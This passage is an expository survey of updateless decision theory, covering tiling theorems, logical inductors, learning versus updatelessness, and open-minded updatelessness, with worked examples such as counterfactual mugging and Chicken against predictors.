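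The third theorem's fairness assumption suits an evidential rule better than a causal rule that counts only the effects of each act. Rewriting the code at 7 a.m. affects the 8 a.m. forecast, but taking one box at noon doesn't. A causal agent therefore gives the rewrite and the later act different values, contrary to step 1. An evidential agent can treat both as equally good evidence about the forecast.

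Alice shows that they need not be. Deploying a program that keeps its dollar is worth $5 to her, but she expects about $0 given that her updateless program itself decides to keep the dollar. Finnveden made this objection in a comment on Demski's *in defense of open minded udt* (2024), before the theorems appeared. Demski replied that one could assume an act has the same correlations as an earlier modification that enforces it. In his view, the two differ only in how the agent arrives at its policy, which makes no difference in a fair environment.

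Finnveden thought this was a big assumption. A person deciding how to program an AI probably correlates mostly with other people and other evolved species, while a vastly more capable AI making the corresponding decision 1,000 years later probably correlates mostly with other such AIs. Demski granted that UDT may need a generalisation. He would count it as a success if UDT still chose a sensible successor in cases where it doesn't tile.

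#### Agents that are unsure of their calculations

The theorems use ordinary probabilities, so they don't yet apply to a logically updateless agent. For such an agent, Demski and colleagues offer only a conjecture. They say that earlier work with Soto on logical inductors produced a version of UDT that wasn't very good and didn't produce a tiling theorem.

One proposal builds on an unpublished idea of Sam Eisenstat's that would supply the prior a logical inductor lacks. The agent treats tomorrow's complete price list as an observation. Today's price for each statement must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a share equally likely to cost 30 or 70 cents tomorrow must cost 50 cents today. Moving to tomorrow's prices then counts as an ordinary Bayesian update, and a policy can assign an act to each possible list. But a market that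 assigns probability 1 to its prices never changing also meets these conditions, so stronger conditions are needed.

Demski and colleagues also want the agent to recover from a poor prior by acting as if it had updated whenever that helps. In their example, a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before a bet with a $10 payment and a $100 prize. If ten practice tosses all land on the losing side, the chance of losing the next toss is 11/12, just above 10/11, the point at which paying stops being worthwhile. UDT 1.1 then refuses to pay if the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those ten tosses, but it pays, as it would with a fair coin, if she considers what it would do after every possible set of practice tosses. Nobody has yet shown how to get similar behaviour from beliefs about calculations.

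### Keeping a policy chosen in ignorance

Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, objects to self-consistency as the standard for a rational agent. A bad prior is a set of mistaken beliefs. Most agents can correct such beliefs by learning, but an updateless agent keeps acting on them. Wyeth found no agreement among updateless decision theorists about how early the agent's prior should be. The most extreme answer is a prior from before the agent existed, containing no knowledge of the universe except perhaps what pure reason reveals.

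Wyeth thinks extending updatelessness to logical beliefs makes it worse, because an agent that was once wrong about mathematics could follow a stupid strategy forever, and he would not build a robot that way. The objection is strongest against an agent that picks one policy for all time, whereas Demski's early stage chooses again for later problems, using better prices.

Wyeth's alternative is son of EDT, which commits to each policy using everything it knows at the time. It should do well in the versions of Newcomb's problem that it anticipates. It might need to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should modify itself, and by then its logical beliefs would be better.

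But a new agent could modify itself immediately, while it still knows almost nothing. Wyeth thinks any decision theory would struggle in that situation. Since EDT doesn't tile, the agent might modify itself in increasingly strange ways and end up with a policy nobody understands. Wyeth suspects people could still analyse its behaviour in the cases they care about, though there may be no neat general theory of it.

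### Choosers that go on learning

Soto describes Demski's scheme as slow-learning policy selection, because the early stage also learns from one problem to the next, but more slowly than the late stage. It may recommend paying in counterfactual mugging for a long time and then stop recommending it. Soto believes that any problem this approach can't solve has no solution.

Under this approach, successive early stages can disagree. Suppose every problem is the same $100 bet on the same digit of pi, which has the losing parity, and the market works out the digit on day 20. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm, the agent pays on every problem up to number 1,048,575, because its early stage lasts at most 19 days. It refuses from problem 1,048,576 on. At day-19 prices, each of those refusals gives up an expected $450, so the 19-day stage would prefer to bind the 20-day stage to keep paying.

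Demski's defense of this kind of change starts from a similar bet. A predictor tosses one coin, and every week she asks the agent for another $100 because of that toss. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have paid the agent $10,000 in each week for which she predicted it would pay. If utility is linear in money, UDT pays every week forever, since repeating the bet increases the possible loss and the possible gain by the same factor.

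Demski's stronger example is Lizard World. Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance of living on Earth and a 50% chance of living among lizards who reward agents for having updateful policies. If paying in a $10,000 mugging is worth $4,950 on Earth and the lizards offer more than that, UDT refuses to pay on Earth, even after learning that it is there, because it still chooses by its prior. Wei Dai replied that any Bayesian agent can have a strange prior, such as one that promises a reward in heaven for not eating apples. Demski agreed but thinks UDT has fewer ways to recover. Another commenter suggested that lizards with the opposite tastes might cancel the effect. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, though he doubts that everything would cancel.

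#### When an updateless agent can learn

UDT can sometimes learn without updating. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it should want puppies or rainbows, and it will later find out which. Making rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are right, making puppies is worth 90 if puppies are right, and making the wrong thing is worth nothing. The policy "make whichever turns out to be right" has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, which beats always making rainbows (50) or always making puppies (45).

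But each hypothesis might also value what happens in the branch where the other is right. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while the policy that depends on the answer is still worth 95. The agent will make rainbows even after learning that it should want puppies.

Demski considers a condition, Eventual Learning, that prevents this kind of permanent mistake. At time t, the agent follows UDT using its beliefs from an earlier time f(t), where f increases without limit. It eventually stops paying for the single coin toss. This makes it dynamically inconsistent, because its earlier self would have preferred it to keep paying. Demski isn't sure that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and leaves open when ordinary UDT would satisfy it.

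He also explores a compromise in which the two branches bargain. Suppose the predictor will ask five times and the agent starts with $500. If the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches, it pays twice, because $300 × $20,500 is larger than the product for any other number of payments. But the branch that pays gains nothing from this bet, so it would need some wider agreement to have a reason to bargain.

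Soto objected that even if an agent pays in some rounds and refuses in others, learning still conflicts with staying uncertain within each round. Demski accepted that, but still thinks an agent can get some of the benefits of both across many rounds.

#### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that have not imagined some possibility at all, rather than agents that gave it a low probability. A closed-minded agent keeps its plan when a new possibility occurs to it, while an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of, and follows the best policy still available according to that prior.

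In one version of Chicken, a predictor moves first, after foreseeing Alice's policy. Alice gets 0 if she holds and the predictor yields, −1 if she yields to a predictor who holds, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor always does what is best for herself, so against her Alice should have a policy of holding. But some predictors are "crazy" and hold whatever Alice does. If the prior probability of a crazy predictor is c, a policy of always holding is worth −10c, while a policy of yielding to a predictor who holds is worth −1. Alice should therefore yield if c is above 1/10.

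Suppose Alice thinks of crazy predictors only when she sees the predictor hold, and then decides she should have given them a probability of one half. If she is closed-minded, she keeps holding, which she now values at −5. If she is open-minded, she yields and gets −1. But a normal predictor can foresee that holding will make Alice think of crazy predictors and yield. The normal predictor therefore holds too, and Alice gets −1 against her instead of 0.

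So an open-minded agent gives up some of its protection against exploitation. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the best policy by its revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation, and they prefer following the best policy. A reader of the forum version, *open minded updatelessness*, objected that an agent loses value if it can revoke its commitments. Macé and colleagues replied that it loses no expected value when judged from the start.

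Their theory doesn't specify the choice rule. It weights outcomes by their probability "supposing" that Alice follows a policy, and the example assumes that the predictor responds to that policy. They also leave logical unawareness for later work, although a short early stage is much like Alice with regard to statements too long for it to trade.

An open-minded agent might not endorse itself either. According to Macé and colleagues, it could want to become closed-minded if staying open took too much computation, or if it expected to acquire beliefs or preferences that it now rejects. It might also want this because other agents can simulate a closed-minded policy more easily, which makes the policy a more effective commitment.
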